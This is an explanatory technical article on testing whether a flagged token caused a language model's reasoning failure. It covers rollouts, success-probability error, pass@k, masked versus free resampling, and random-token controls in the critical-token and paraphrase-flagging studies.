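# Testing whether a flagged token caused a reasoning failure: token substitution, rollouts and random controls

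## Tokens, rollouts and the three checks

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything it has written so far. A sampling procedure then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. On a reasoning problem, the model writes out its working before it answers. The full text, ending with the answer, is called its trace.

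Some reasoning traces end in a wrong answer. Since 2024, several research groups have looked for the single token at which such a trace went wrong, partly to understand how models fail and partly to correct them. To test whether that token caused the failure, researchers restart the model from it many times, or replace it with another token, and compare the results with those for random tokens.

Because the model draws each token at random, two traces on the same problem may match for fifty tokens and then differ. Each new token becomes input for all later steps, so a small difference can grow. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A model working out who the British head of state is may write "The current year is" and continue with 2021, which leads to Queen Elizabeth, or with 2024, which leads to King Charles. The draw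 also depends on settings. A low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and many set-ups discard improbable tokens altogether. At the extreme, the procedure always takes the most likely token, called the greedy token, and every run produces the same trace.

*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows a trace in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has to add up the distinct prime factors of 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. The model wrote a 7 where the 3 belonged and answered 22 instead of 25. The trace could still recover until that 7, after which most continuations failed.

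### Ways of flagging a token

*Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses the most direct method, which restarts the model 64 times from every token of a wrong trace and flags the first token from which no attempt succeeds, provided the tokens after it also meet a further condition. The computation required grows with the square of the trace's length, so it is worth looking for signals that need less.

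One way to flag tokens is to measure the model's own uncertainty, using the probabilities it already produces. Token entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, measures how spread out those probabilities are and is near zero when the model is almost certain. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) computes entropy, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and similar signals over stretches of a trace to predict whether the trace will fail. Another way is to look for disagreement between models. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a weak model's probabilities with a stronger model's and marks the places where they differ most.

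Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Cracks*, reword the question instead. They place the original trace after the reworded question and mark the tokens that are no longer the model's top prediction. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use attribution scores to work backwards from a mistake. They take the gap between the model's scores for a wrong token and a correct alternative, then divide it among the earlier tokens and the model's internal states.

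Flagging a token as the cause of a failure implies that if the model had written something else there, with the same text before it, it would have reached the right answer more often. It also implies that changing this token helps more than changing most other tokens in the trace.

A plausible explanation isn't enough to establish that the stray 7 caused the wrong answer. Anyone can check that the factorisation is wrong, which makes the 7 a likely suspect, but someone reading the finished trace already knows that the answer was wrong too. The text alone doesn't show whether the model was heading for a wrong answer anyway, or how often it would have caught the slip (models do sometimes write "But wait" and correct their arithmetic).

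*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects evidence that explanations of AI systems are too easy to produce. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had not corrected for the number of comparisons in their analysis. Methods for explaining neural networks produce similar artefacts. Several give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper proposes testing each explanation against an explicit alternative, a case where the explanation should fail. For a flagged token, the obvious alternative is a randomly chosen token.

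A flag's ability to predict failure is also weak evidence that the flagged token caused it. A hard problem makes a model both uncertain and wrong, so uncertainty can predict wrong answers even when no single token caused them. Agreement between two kinds of flag is weak evidence for the same reason. Shen and colleagues find that the places where their models disagree overlap strongly with the places where the weak model is uncertain, as we would expect if both signals simply mark difficult spots.

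Tan and colleagues used a substitution test to select cases. They kept a failure only if replacing the wrong token with the alternative brought the model back to a correct trajectory. They also required agreement on which token was wrong and a clear preference for that token over the alternative. The share of failures that passed these filters ranged from 17% on GAIA2, a benchmark of agent tasks, to 41% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. So a clean single-token account fit only a minority of failures on each of the four benchmarks they studied, even before any test of whether random tokens would have worked as well.

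### Success probability and its error

A prefix is the part of a trace up to a given token, and a rollout is a fresh continuation that the model generates from the prefix to a final answer. The tests rely on the prefix's success probability p, which is the chance that a rollout from it reaches the correct answer. Lin and colleagues call this a correctness score, while Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call it the potential in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*. There are too many possible continuations to compute p exactly, so researchers estimate it as the proportion of N rollouts that reach the correct answer.

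Each rollout is either right or wrong, which gives the estimate the familiar standard error of a proportion:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

with the estimate standing in for the unknown p. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out. With 64 rollouts and p near one half, the standard error is 0.0625 and the interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.62. Doubling to 128 rollouts only brings the standard error down to 0.044. The error of a difference is larger still, the square root of the two squared errors added together. For two neighbouring tokens with 64 rollouts each it comes to about 0.09 in the middle of the scale, so an apparent drop of ten percentage points may be nothing at all.

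Measurements agree well with this theory. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 rollouts at each position for two questions, split them into groups and measured how much the groups disagreed. Independent sampling predicts that disagreement falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, which gives a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes, and they measured a slope of −0.49.

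If none of 64 rollouts succeeds, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. A prefix with a true success probability of 4.6% would still fail all 64 times about one time in twenty. Testing every token of a 300-token trace for a drop, at a 5% false-alarm rate, produces about 15 false alarms on average even if the success probability never changes. A flagged token therefore has to be confirmed with new rollouts, not the ones used to flag it.

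Averaging over many traces can also lead to an understated standard error. A hundred traces with 64 rollouts each give 6,400 answers, but answers to the same question are correlated, and Miller warns against pooling them as if they were independent. In his example, the true success rate varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The pooled formula gives a standard error of 0.006 for the average, but the correct figure, computed from one mean score per question, is 0.029, nearly five times as large. With 64 rollouts per question, adding more barely reduces the error, so a more precise average requires more questions.

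Success probability also depends only on the final answer, so a rollout that reaches the right number by poor reasoning still counts as a success. Bachmann and colleagues studied correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, on the mathematics competition AIME 2024. In 20% of these traces, success probability stayed low until a late jump, a pattern they link almost entirely to guessing.

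### pass@k

Many experiments report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct. With k = 1 this is just the average accuracy. For a single prefix with a known p it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and one might think of putting the estimated p into that expression. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that the result is biased. They generate n rollouts instead, with n at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

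pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of k-sized groups, among the n rollouts, that contain no correct answer.

Suppose p is 0.5 and we use two rollouts to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. The rollouts yield no correct answers a quarter of the time, one half the time, and two a quarter of the time. Substituting the observed proportion for p in 1 − (1 − p)² gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in those cases, an average of 0.625. The estimator of Chen and colleagues gives 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.75. It requires independent draws from the same starting point, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains.

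A large k makes weak prefixes look almost as good as strong ones. With p = 0.05, pass@64 is 0.96, and with p = 0.30 it is 1 to nine decimal places, so a sixfold difference in accuracy almost disappears. Lucky guesses also count for more, because one correct rollout is enough to pass. Pass@1 is usually more informative for judging whether a token matters.

### The three checks

Researchers can use these tools to examine a flagged token in three ways. Shi and colleagues run all three checks on tokens they find with their paraphrase method, each time with random tokens for comparison.

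Truncated-rollout accuracy is the share of rollouts that succeed when the trace is cut just after the flagged token and the model continues from there. If the token ruined the reasoning, few rollouts should succeed. The error persistence check repeats the measurement from tokens slightly later in the trace. Accuracy that stays low suggests the reasoning was damaged, whereas a drop that recovers within a few tokens may be noise or a slip that the model repairs.

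Neither measurement changes the flagged token, which limits what they can show. Suppose a trace became hopeless at token 40. Rollouts from token 90 and every later token would also fail, so a method that flagged token 90 would get perfect scores on both checks, even though the damage happened fifty tokens earlier. Rollouts also fail from every token, first to last, when the problem is beyond the model's ability.

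In a replacement test, the experimenter replaces the flagged token with a different one and lets the model continue from there. A rise in accuracy is evidence that the original token was harmful, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because everything after the replaced token is also new. The experimenter chose the trace because it failed, so almost any fresh run will look like an improvement. If the model solves the problem 30% of the time from scratch, replacing a harmless token near the beginning will also give roughly 30%.

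Experimenters therefore compare the substitution with a random control. They can intervene at random positions, which tests whether the flagged position matters more than others, or insert random substitutes at the flagged position, which tests whether the choice of substitute matters. In either case, only improvement beyond the control's counts as evidence for the flag.

### Keeping, replacing and resampling

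"Replacing" a token can mean two things. In masked replacement, the experimenter forbids the flagged token and the model must choose another. In free resampling, the model continues from just before the flagged position with no token forbidden, so it may well draw the same token again. The two procedures can give very different numbers on the same trace.

Let q be the probability that the model draws the flagged token at its position. Write p_before for the success probability of the prefix that stops just before that token, p_keep for the success probability with the token in place, and p_replace for the success probability under masked replacement. A rollout from just before the token must either draw it or draw something else. With probability q it draws the flagged token and then succeeds with probability p_keep. With probability 1 − q it draws another token, and then it is in exactly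 the situation that masked replacement creates, so it succeeds with probability p_replace. Adding the two routes gives

p_before = q × p_keep + (1 − q) × p_replace

*Forking Paths*, by Bigelow and colleagues, uses the general form of this identity, weighting the outcomes after each possible next token by that token's probability. The identity is exact provided that q comes from the same sampling settings as the rollouts and masked replacement chooses among the remaining tokens in proportion to their original probabilities. If the experimenter inserts one hand-picked substitute instead, the result is that substitute's success probability, which may be well above or below p_replace.

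Suppose a flagged token has q = 0.8 and no rollout from it can succeed, so p_keep = 0. If p_before is 0.06, then 0.06 = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × p_replace, and p_replace is 0.30. Free resampling gives 6% accuracy, because the model samples the same token again four times out of five, while masked replacement gives 30%. Both figures are right, because free resampling estimates p_before, the model's chance of success when it reaches that point, and masked replacement estimates p_replace, its chance when that token is excluded.

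The gap widens as the model assigns a higher probability to the flagged token. In the table, only q changes, while p_keep stays at 0 and p_replace at 0.30.

| q | p_before | Expected successes in 64 free rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 17.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 9.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.06 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.2 |

In the bottom row, free resampling will usually produce no successes. An experimenter could easily conclude that the trace was already bound to fail before the flagged token, but masking would show that it could still succeed.

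Rearranging the identity gives the fall in success probability at the token:

p_before − p_keep = (1 − q) × (p_replace − p_keep)

Probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the fall cannot exceed 1 − q. A token that the model draws 99% of the time can lower success probability by at most one percentage point. If an experiment measures a fall of 20 points at such a token, the fall is sampling noise, or the rollouts used different settings from those that gave q.

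One could skip the masking, measure p_before by free resampling and solve for p_replace, but this multiplies the error in p_before by 1/(1 − q). In the worked example, the standard error of p_before with 64 rollouts is about 0.03. Dividing by 1 − q = 0.2 raises it to 0.15, so the 95% interval for p_replace runs from about 0.01 to 0.59. With 64 masked rollouts, the standard error of p_replace is 0.06.

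## Critical tokens found by exhaustive rollouts, tested without random tokens

Lin and colleagues score each token of a wrong trace by the share of its 64 rollouts that reach the right answer. The critical token is the first one in the trace that meets two conditions:

- its own score is 0, so none of its 64 rollouts succeeded;
- every later token scores below 5%, which with 64 rollouts means at most three successes.

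The second condition excludes temporary lows. If a trace scores 0% at one token but 10% a little later, after the model corrects a mistake, the earlier token doesn't count.

Their example is a word problem in which Mathilda pays a first instalment of $125 on a debt and has 75% left to pay. The question is how much she owed originally. The answer is $500, because $125 is a quarter of the debt. The model wrote "She owed $125 initially", took 75% of that and answered $93.75. The critical token is "owed". After that word, the obvious way to finish the sentence is with the only sum of money in the question, which turns the instalment into the whole debt. If the model writes "paid" instead, it can then work out that $125 is 25% of the total and divide.

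Five months earlier, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) described a binary search for the first wrong reasoning step, which it locates by finding where rollouts stop succeeding. The search restarts the model from the middle of a solution, then moves to the second half if any rollout succeeds and to the first half if none do. Lin and colleagues applied the same test to single tokens, and also checked whether the token it finds is the one a person would mark as the mistake.

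### Why almost every wrong trace has one

The traces came from the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3. Lin and colleagues randomly picked 100 wrong traces from the training problems of MATH and another 100 from those of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They found a critical token in each of the 100 MATH traces and in 99 of the GSM8K traces. In the remaining trace, they found only a token that met the first condition. They concluded from these counts that critical tokens exist.

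But the definition alone almost guarantees this result. By the last token of a trace that ends in a wrong answer, the model has already given its answer, so every rollout from there is wrong and the token scores 0. No later tokens can violate the second condition, so the last token qualifies if no earlier one does. This fails only if the model reaches the right answer after the trace has ended, for instance by continuing and writing a second answer. That may be what happened in the odd GSM8K trace, though Lin and colleagues don't explain it.

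If the model can never solve a problem, the score is 0 from the start, so the first token qualifies as critical even if it is harmless.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) show how common such hopeless cases can be. They ran two of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems, divided the traces into steps of at least 400 tokens and drew 8 or 16 rollouts from regularly spaced steps. They called a trace unrecoverable from the first point where its estimated success probability was 10% or less and stayed there. More than half of the wrong traces were unrecoverable before the model had written anything. When a trace became unrecoverable partway through, its success probability just beforehand was usually already low, although in some traces it was still above 25%.

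So in those models the last drop was usually small. Lin and colleagues worked with an older model, easier problems and single tokens, so the proportions may not carry over. Still, a critical token could mark a sudden collapse, the end of a slow decline or a problem that was too hard for the model from the start, and finding one doesn't show which.

Chance can also decide which token gets flagged. Suppose the true success probability is 1% at each of the last hundred tokens of a trace. Each token then has a 53% chance of scoring 0, and the chance that all hundred score below 5% is about two in three. The critical token is therefore usually the first of the hundred whose rollouts all fail, even though no token in that stretch changed the probability of success.

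### Critical tokens and marked mistakes

Lin and colleagues compared the critical tokens with error tokens that human annotators had marked. The two differed in 65% of the GSM8K traces and 87% of the MATH traces.

| Critical token compared with the marked error | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 33 | 56 |
| Same token | 35 | 13 |
| Later | 32 | 31 |

When the critical token comes after the marked mistake, the model could still recover from that mistake. By definition, the token just before the critical one must have had at least one successful rollout, as the next part explains. When the critical token comes before the marked mistake, all 64 rollouts from that token failed even though the model had not yet written the mistake. Lin and colleagues suggest that critical tokens can reveal a problem before the error becomes evident. In some of these cases, all 64 rollouts may also have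 failed by chance.

Rollout scores estimate the model's potential to finish correctly from a given step, not whether that step is right, as *SCAN* (2025) points out in its study of errors in automatically labelled reasoning steps. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes the two ways these labels go wrong. A correct step looks wrong if the model fails to solve the rest within a limited number of rollouts, and a wrong step looks right if the model later corrects itself. Both papers are about training data, but the same two mechanisms would put a critical token before or after the marked error.

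This also affects the binary search, which treats the absence of successful rollouts as a sign that the mistake has already happened. In more than half of the MATH traces, that would have been false at the critical token. This is less of a problem when working with whole steps, because a critical token and a marked error a few words apart may fall in the same step.

I wouldn't read the mismatch as a failure of the method, though.

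An exact match is a strict criterion. In a trace of 100 tokens, a randomly chosen token would match the marked error 1% of the time, so agreement of 35% and 13% is far above chance. Some failures also have no obvious token to mark, such as the 25 of the 200 traces where the model left out a step and the 22 where the text degenerated. Calculation errors are the clearest case, but even there the critical token differed from the marked one in 34 of 60 GSM8K traces and 43 of 54 MATH traces.

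Lin and colleagues also sorted the critical tokens by type. Numbers were the largest group in GSM8K, with 32 of 100, and operators such as plus signs were the largest in MATH, with 31. Both are common in worked arithmetic, so these counts are hard to interpret without knowing how often each type appears among ordinary tokens.

### The replacement test and what the definition guarantees

Lin and colleagues tested whether the critical token mattered by using masked replacement, with the model sampling the substitute from its own probabilities. Their results for the two datasets were very close. The table shows them next to two calculated columns, which give what pass@k would be if every trace had the same success probability, either 30% or 1/64.

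| k | Measured, lower dataset | Measured, higher dataset | Calculated, 30% in every trace | Calculated, 1/64 in every trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 40.5% | 42.0% | 51.0% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 52.3% | 54.1% | 76.0% | 6.1% |
| 8 | 64.7% | 66.2% | 94.2% | 11.8% |
| 16 | 76.3% | 77.8% | 99.7% | 22.3% |
| 32 | 85.3% | 88.0% | 100.0% | 39.6% |
| 64 | 91.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 63.5% |

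With the critical token kept, Lin and colleagues put pass@k at zero for every k.

The measured curves climb much more slowly than the 30% column, so p, the chance that replacement rescues a trace, must have varied widely between traces. Pass@1 is the average of p and pass@2 is the average of 2p − p², so the first two rows give a standard deviation for p of about 0.32 around a mean of 0.30. Replacement rescued some traces most of the time and others hardly ever. With 100 traces per dataset, the 95% interval for pass@1 is roughly 24% to 36%.

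The zeros, however, come from how the tokens were selected, not from a measurement. Lin and colleagues say that the zeros hold "based on the definition of a critical token". They selected these tokens for having no successes in 64 rollouts, which is compatible with a true success probability of up to about 4.6%. On a fresh set of 64 rollouts, a token with that probability would have a pass@64 of 95%, and one with a probability of just 1% would have a pass@64 of 47%.

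The definition also favours the replacement arm, because the critical token is the first to qualify. The token just before it also meets the second condition, since the critical token scores 0 and all later tokens score below 5%. If that earlier token had also scored 0, it would have been the critical token, so it must have had at least one success in 64. The only exception is when the critical token opens the trace and has no token before it.

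If no rollout containing the critical token can succeed, then by the identity given earlier, forbidding that token gives a success rate at least as high as that of the preceding prefix. Even a prefix with a true success rate of 1/64 would have a pass@64 of about 64%, as the last column shows, so the test was already likely to show some recovery.

In the hypothetical stretch with a 1% success probability, no token has any effect, so replacing the flagged token leaves the probability at 1%. Yet the test would give a pass@64 of 47% with the token replaced and zero with it kept. At pass@1, the spurious gap is only one percentage point.

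The pass@1 result is therefore more convincing. A rate of 30% is about nineteen times the 1/64 minimum, and far above any rate that the kept tokens could plausibly have averaged. The high pass@64 also did not depend mainly on traces that succeeded only once. If Lin and colleagues drew 64 rollouts per trace and used the standard estimator, a trace with exactly one success has a pass@32 of one half, and the rise between the last two rows means there were at most 11 such traces in one dataset and 14 in the other. Ko and colleagues interpret critical tokens as places where failure has already set in. They applied the definition to seven other models and found that free resampling from just before the token succeeded about 5–15% of the time on GSM1K, a newer set of school problems.

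Drawing 64 new rollouts with the critical token kept would have replaced the assumed zeros with real estimates and taken very little compute compared with the search.

### What random tokens would have added

The 30% shows that the model often recovers when it has to avoid the critical token, but not that avoiding a neighbouring token would help less. In one version of the paper, Lin and colleagues conclude that other tokens "do not exhibit this decisive property", although they tested replacement only on critical tokens.

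A random-token arm would use the same 200 traces, forbid the token at a random position in each and draw 64 rollouts as before. It would be best to analyse positions before and after the critical token separately, because they test different things.

Before the critical token, the trace can still recover, often with a better chance than later, so forbidding a harmless token there might well give 30% or more. That wouldn't rule out "owed" as a cause of the failure, but it would mean that backing up to almost any earlier point works as well as finding the critical token. An arm that restarted each problem from scratch would help for the same reason.

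Fewer than 5% of ordinary rollouts succeed after the critical token, but forbidding a near-certain token later in the trace could still rescue it. If random replacements at these later positions also raised the success rate to 30%, much of the benefit would come from disrupting the model's usual continuation, and the trace would still be recoverable after the critical token. If they brought the rate to only 2%, the critical token would look much more like the last good place to intervene.

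Shi and colleagues later ran part of this comparison. They loosened the two thresholds to about 5% and 10%, searched exhaustively for critical tokens in 100 wrong GSM8K traces, and found that replacing those tokens corrected more answers than sampling whole new traces. They compared random tokens only with tokens flagged by paraphrasing, not with those found by exhaustive search.

### Critical tokens as training targets

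Lin and colleagues wanted critical tokens mainly to improve direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In mathematics, a right and a wrong solution to the same problem share most of their words, so making the wrong solution less likely can also make the right one less likely. Concentrating the training on the few tokens that make a solution wrong would reduce this side effect.

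Exhaustive rollouts are too expensive for a whole training set, so Lin and colleagues estimated which tokens were critical. They trained one copy of the model on its own correct traces and another on its most common kinds of wrong trace. Each token y in a wrong trace then gets a score s from the probabilities that the two copies assign to it:

log s = (1 + β) log P_correct(y) − β log P_wrong(y) − log Z

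β sets the strength of the contrast and Z is a normalising constant. A low score means the token is typical of wrong traces and unusual in correct ones, as "owed" is in the debt problem. Scoring tokens this way on GSM8K took as little as 0.002% of the computation that rollouts would have needed. The training method, cDPO, uses the scores to weight the tokens of rejected answers.

Lin and colleagues tested cDPO on Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and on DeepSeekMath-7B. They report that it reached 77.2% accuracy on GSM8K and 33.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and outperformed ordinary DPO and two of its variants. The 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 67.9% on GSM8K, and varying the share of wrong traces used to train the second copy changed its accuracy by less than two points.

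These gains support using the scores as a training signal, as Lin and colleagues did, but they are weaker evidence of what caused any particular wrong answer. Penalising words that are common in wrong solutions and rare in right ones could raise accuracy even if most failures had no single decisive token. Giving the same weights to randomly chosen tokens would show how much of the gain depends on which tokens are chosen.

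## Tokens flagged by paraphrasing, tested against random tokens

Unlike Lin and colleagues, Shi and colleagues compared the tokens they flagged with random ones. Their method, published in February 2026, finds suspect tokens by rewording the question. It needs far less computation than a search by rollouts because the model only has to reprocess a trace it has already generated.

### Flagging a token by rewording the question

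The idea is that a sound reasoning step should follow from the problem however someone words it. If different wording would have led the model to write something else at some position, the token there may depend more on the phrasing than on the problem. Flagging takes four steps:

1. The model answers the original question with one greedy trace.
2. The same model writes several paraphrases of the question, four for mathematics problems and three for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.
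3. Shi and colleagues put each paraphrase in front of the unchanged trace and run the model over the combined text. At every position, this gives the model's probabilities for the next token. A position becomes a candidate if the model's top choice there no longer matches the trace.
4. They rank the candidates by the gap in probability between the new top choice and the token in the trace.

Every token in a greedy trace was the top choice under the original wording, so any mismatch comes from the paraphrase. The third step generates no text, and Shi and colleagues found that it took very little of the running time.

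One of their examples involves the words "subtracting" and "winning". Suppose the trace contains "subtracting", and under the original wording the model gave it a probability of 0.48 and "winning" 0.41 (all figures here are invented). After a paraphrase, the probabilities are 0.22 and 0.63. "Winning" is now the top choice, so the position becomes a candidate with a gap of 0.41. The choice matters because "subtracting" commits the model to taking a quantity away, while "winning" would usually lead it to add one. Elsewhere in the trace, the paraphrase might make "therefore" slightly more likely than "so", at 0.45 against 0.42. That mismatch ranks far lower because its gap is only 0.03.

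The original probabilities in this example were close, which is probably typical, because reversing the order of 0.98 and 0.01 takes a much larger shift than reversing 0.48 and 0.41. Paraphrasing will therefore tend to flag positions where the top two tokens already had similar probabilities, which matters when choosing random tokens for comparison.

A paraphrase can also change the problem by accident. Shi and colleagues print sample rewordings of a question about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, or 3 bolts in total. Two of the five rewordings call for one and a half times as much white as blue, which makes 5 bolts, and a third calls for slightly less than twice as much white as blue. The model ought to predict different tokens for a different problem. The mismatch then shows where the altered quantity enters the working, and that step may be correct.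 Shi and colleagues tuned the paraphrasing instruction automatically, choosing the version that most improved the model's success on the reworded problems, but the samples suggest that some altered problems still get through.

### The three checks on wrong traces

To validate the flags, Shi and colleagues took 100 wrong GSM8K traces from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and looked for candidate tokens in the early reasoning steps. In each of ten runs, they tested a random 40% of the candidates, then applied the same procedure to randomly selected tokens. They later repeated the experiment with 100 wrong traces on MATH problems.

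Shi and colleagues used looser criteria than Lin and colleagues did. They counted how many tokens had a success rate below 5% when the trace was cut at that token, and how many of the tokens five to ten places later stayed below 10%. They then replaced the tokens and sampled new continuations.

On both datasets, a large proportion of flagged tokens had success rates near zero, and the low rates persisted a few tokens later. Random tokens did better on both measures, and replacing them improved accuracy much less than replacing flagged tokens did.

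These experiments test the pool of candidates, not the top-ranked token that the full method would choose. That probably makes the result conservative, since the pool includes weak mismatches like "so" and "therefore".

The ten runs also provide less evidence than ten independent experiments would. Each run draws from the same pool, so two runs share 40% of their tokens on average, and all ten cover more than 99% of the pool. Dividing the spread between runs by √10, as one would for independent experiments, would give an error only about 0.4 times the ordinary standard error for the pool. Even the ordinary standard error is too small, because several candidates can come from one trace, so the number of traces, 100 per dataset, limits the precision.

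### Why low success doesn't identify the cause

An invented example shows what each check can detect. A trace of 100 tokens has a success probability of 30% up to token 39. Token 40 is a mistake that reduces it to 2% for the rest of the trace. The model had a 50% chance of drawing that token, so by the identity given earlier, the success probability after masked replacement is 58%, since 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.58. Replacing any other token leaves the success probability unchanged.

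| Flagged token | Success from the token | Success 5–10 tokens later | Success after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 20, before the mistake | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Token 40, the mistake | 2% | 2% | 58% |
| Token 70, after the mistake | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Tokens 40 and 70 get identical results on the first two checks, although only token 40 did any harm. Only replacement tells them apart.

Comparing with random tokens doesn't solve this problem on the first two checks. A random token falls at position 40 or later 61% of the time. A method that always flags one of the last ten tokens before the answer would have low success every time, so it would easily beat the random control without ever finding the mistake.

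This method fails the replacement check, because replacing its flagged tokens leads to recovery only 2% of the time, against an average of 13.5% for random tokens. But the replacement check has the opposite bias, favoring early tokens. A method that always flags one of the first ten tokens would recover 30% of the time, more than twice the random rate, because replacing such an early token discards the mistake along with nearly everything else. That method fails the first two checks.

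So the checks are much more informative together. In this example, no mixture of harmless early and late tokens can beat random tokens on both success before replacement and success after it. To have low success before replacement more than 61% of the time, the mixture must contain more than 61% late tokens, and then its average recovery falls below 13%. A method that beats the random control on both must therefore find token 40 more often than chance.

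That guarantee doesn't hold when traces differ in difficulty. Suppose four traces all go wrong at token 40 and have a 2% success probability afterwards. Before the mistake, one has a 60% success probability and the other three have 10%. A method flags an early token in the first trace and late tokens in the other three. None of the flagged tokens is the mistake, yet 75% of them have low success, compared with 61% of random tokens, and 16.5% of their replacements succeed, compared with about 10% for random tokens.

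Shi and colleagues report the three checks separately, so their results could in principle include some of this effect. Restricting the candidates to early steps makes it less likely that they come long after the mistake, but it doesn't exclude tokens in a trace that was bound to fail from the start. The same rollouts could be used to solve this by counting how many tokens meet both conditions, with low success when the token is kept and high success when the same token is replaced.

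The error persistence check adds less evidence than it seems to. The success probability at a token is the average of the success probabilities five tokens later, over everything the model might write in between. If it is 2% now, at most a fifth of those continuations can lead to a success probability of 10% or more, because a larger share would push the average above 2%. Traces chosen because they failed are even less likely to include such a recovery. The check still helps catch chance results. For example, if the true success probability at a token is 10%, there is a 12% chance that all 20 rollouts fail, and new rollouts from later tokens would probably show that the estimate was too low.

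### Random tokens in the full method

Shi and colleagues also compared flagged and random tokens in a complete question-answering system. They tested it on whole benchmarks, including problems the model already solves, and never used the correct answer to decide where to intervene or which result to keep.

After flagging a token, the system takes ten candidate tokens for that position, including the original. With each candidate in place, the model completes the trace once after the original question and once after each paraphrase, for a total of 50 rollouts for a mathematics problem and 40 for an ARC question. A candidate's consistency score is the number of paraphrases that lead to the same answer as the original question.

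Suppose one token leads to the answer 25 after the original question and after three of the four paraphrases. It scores 3. Another leads to 22 after the original and after only one paraphrase, so it scores 1, and the system answers 25. To break ties, the system gives more weight to paraphrases that are less similar to the original:

wₙ = exp(−λsₙ) / Σ exp(−λsₘ)

where sₙ is the similarity of paraphrase n to the original, the sum runs over all the paraphrases, and λ is 2. A paraphrase with a similarity of 0.6 therefore counts about 1.8 times as much as one with 0.9.

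The score helps separate right answers from wrong ones. In a sample of GSM8K problems, more than 90% of rollouts with correct answers scored at least 1, compared with about 30% of those with incorrect answers.

For the random control, Shi and colleagues chose the token at random and left the rest of the system unchanged. GSM-Hard uses GSM8K problems with larger numbers, and SVAMP contains short arithmetic word problems. The fourth column comes from a separate control, voting over answers to the paraphrases. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of the improvement over plain reasoning that random tokens already achieve.

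| Benchmark | Plain reasoning | Random tokens | Vote over paraphrases | Flagged tokens | Share of gain from random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.40% | 82.08% | 83.55% | 88.24% | 43% |
| GSM-Hard | 28.00% | 40.29% | 33.16% | 49.73% | 57% |
| MATH500 | 31.00% | 42.12% | 40.60% | 50.00% | 59% |
| SVAMP | 83.00% | 84.77% | 87.70% | 89.60% | 27% |
| ARC-Challenge | 58.91% | 75.68% | 61.63% | 88.31% | 57% |

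On three of the five benchmarks, more than half of the improvement remains when the system picks tokens at random instead of using the flags. On GSM8K, 43% remains, as the full method gains 10.84 points and the version with random tokens gains 4.68.

Without the random-token results, a reader could have attributed the whole gain over plain reasoning to the flagged tokens. Choosing flagged tokens instead of random ones adds between 4.8 points (on SVAMP) and 12.6 points (on ARC).

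Plain reasoning gets 22.6% of GSM8K problems wrong. Replacing random tokens reduces these failures by about a fifth, and replacing flagged tokens reduces them by almost half. These are net figures, since the system can also make right answers wrong. Shi and colleagues argue that correct answers usually stay correct because they tend to be the same across paraphrases, and show one example in which the answer remained correct.

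On the bigger benchmarks, the difference between flagged and random tokens is too large to be chance. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 8.9 points for the 6.2-point gap. The interval for MATH500 is wider, about 2 to 14 points. Both arms used the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem would probably narrow these ranges. On SVAMP, the gain from random tokens is only 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.6, so the true share there could be close to zero or well above 27%.

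The random-token comparison covers only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The full method also raised accuracy on AIME 2024 for two larger models, from 30% to 40% for Qwen3-32B and from 57% to 70% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to three and four problems. Without a random-token comparison for these models, it's also unclear how much the flags contributed.

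### Where the gain from random tokens comes from

Even with random tokens, the system gets dozens of new attempts at each problem and a way of choosing among them. Both could raise accuracy without any information about where the trace went wrong.

Voting over paraphrases tests part of this explanation. The model solves four rewordings of each question ten times from scratch, and the most common answer is used. The full method also draws 40 rollouts from paraphrased mathematics questions, plus ten from the original. Using flagged tokens scores higher than this vote on every benchmark, by margins ranging from 1.9 points on SVAMP to 26.7 on ARC.

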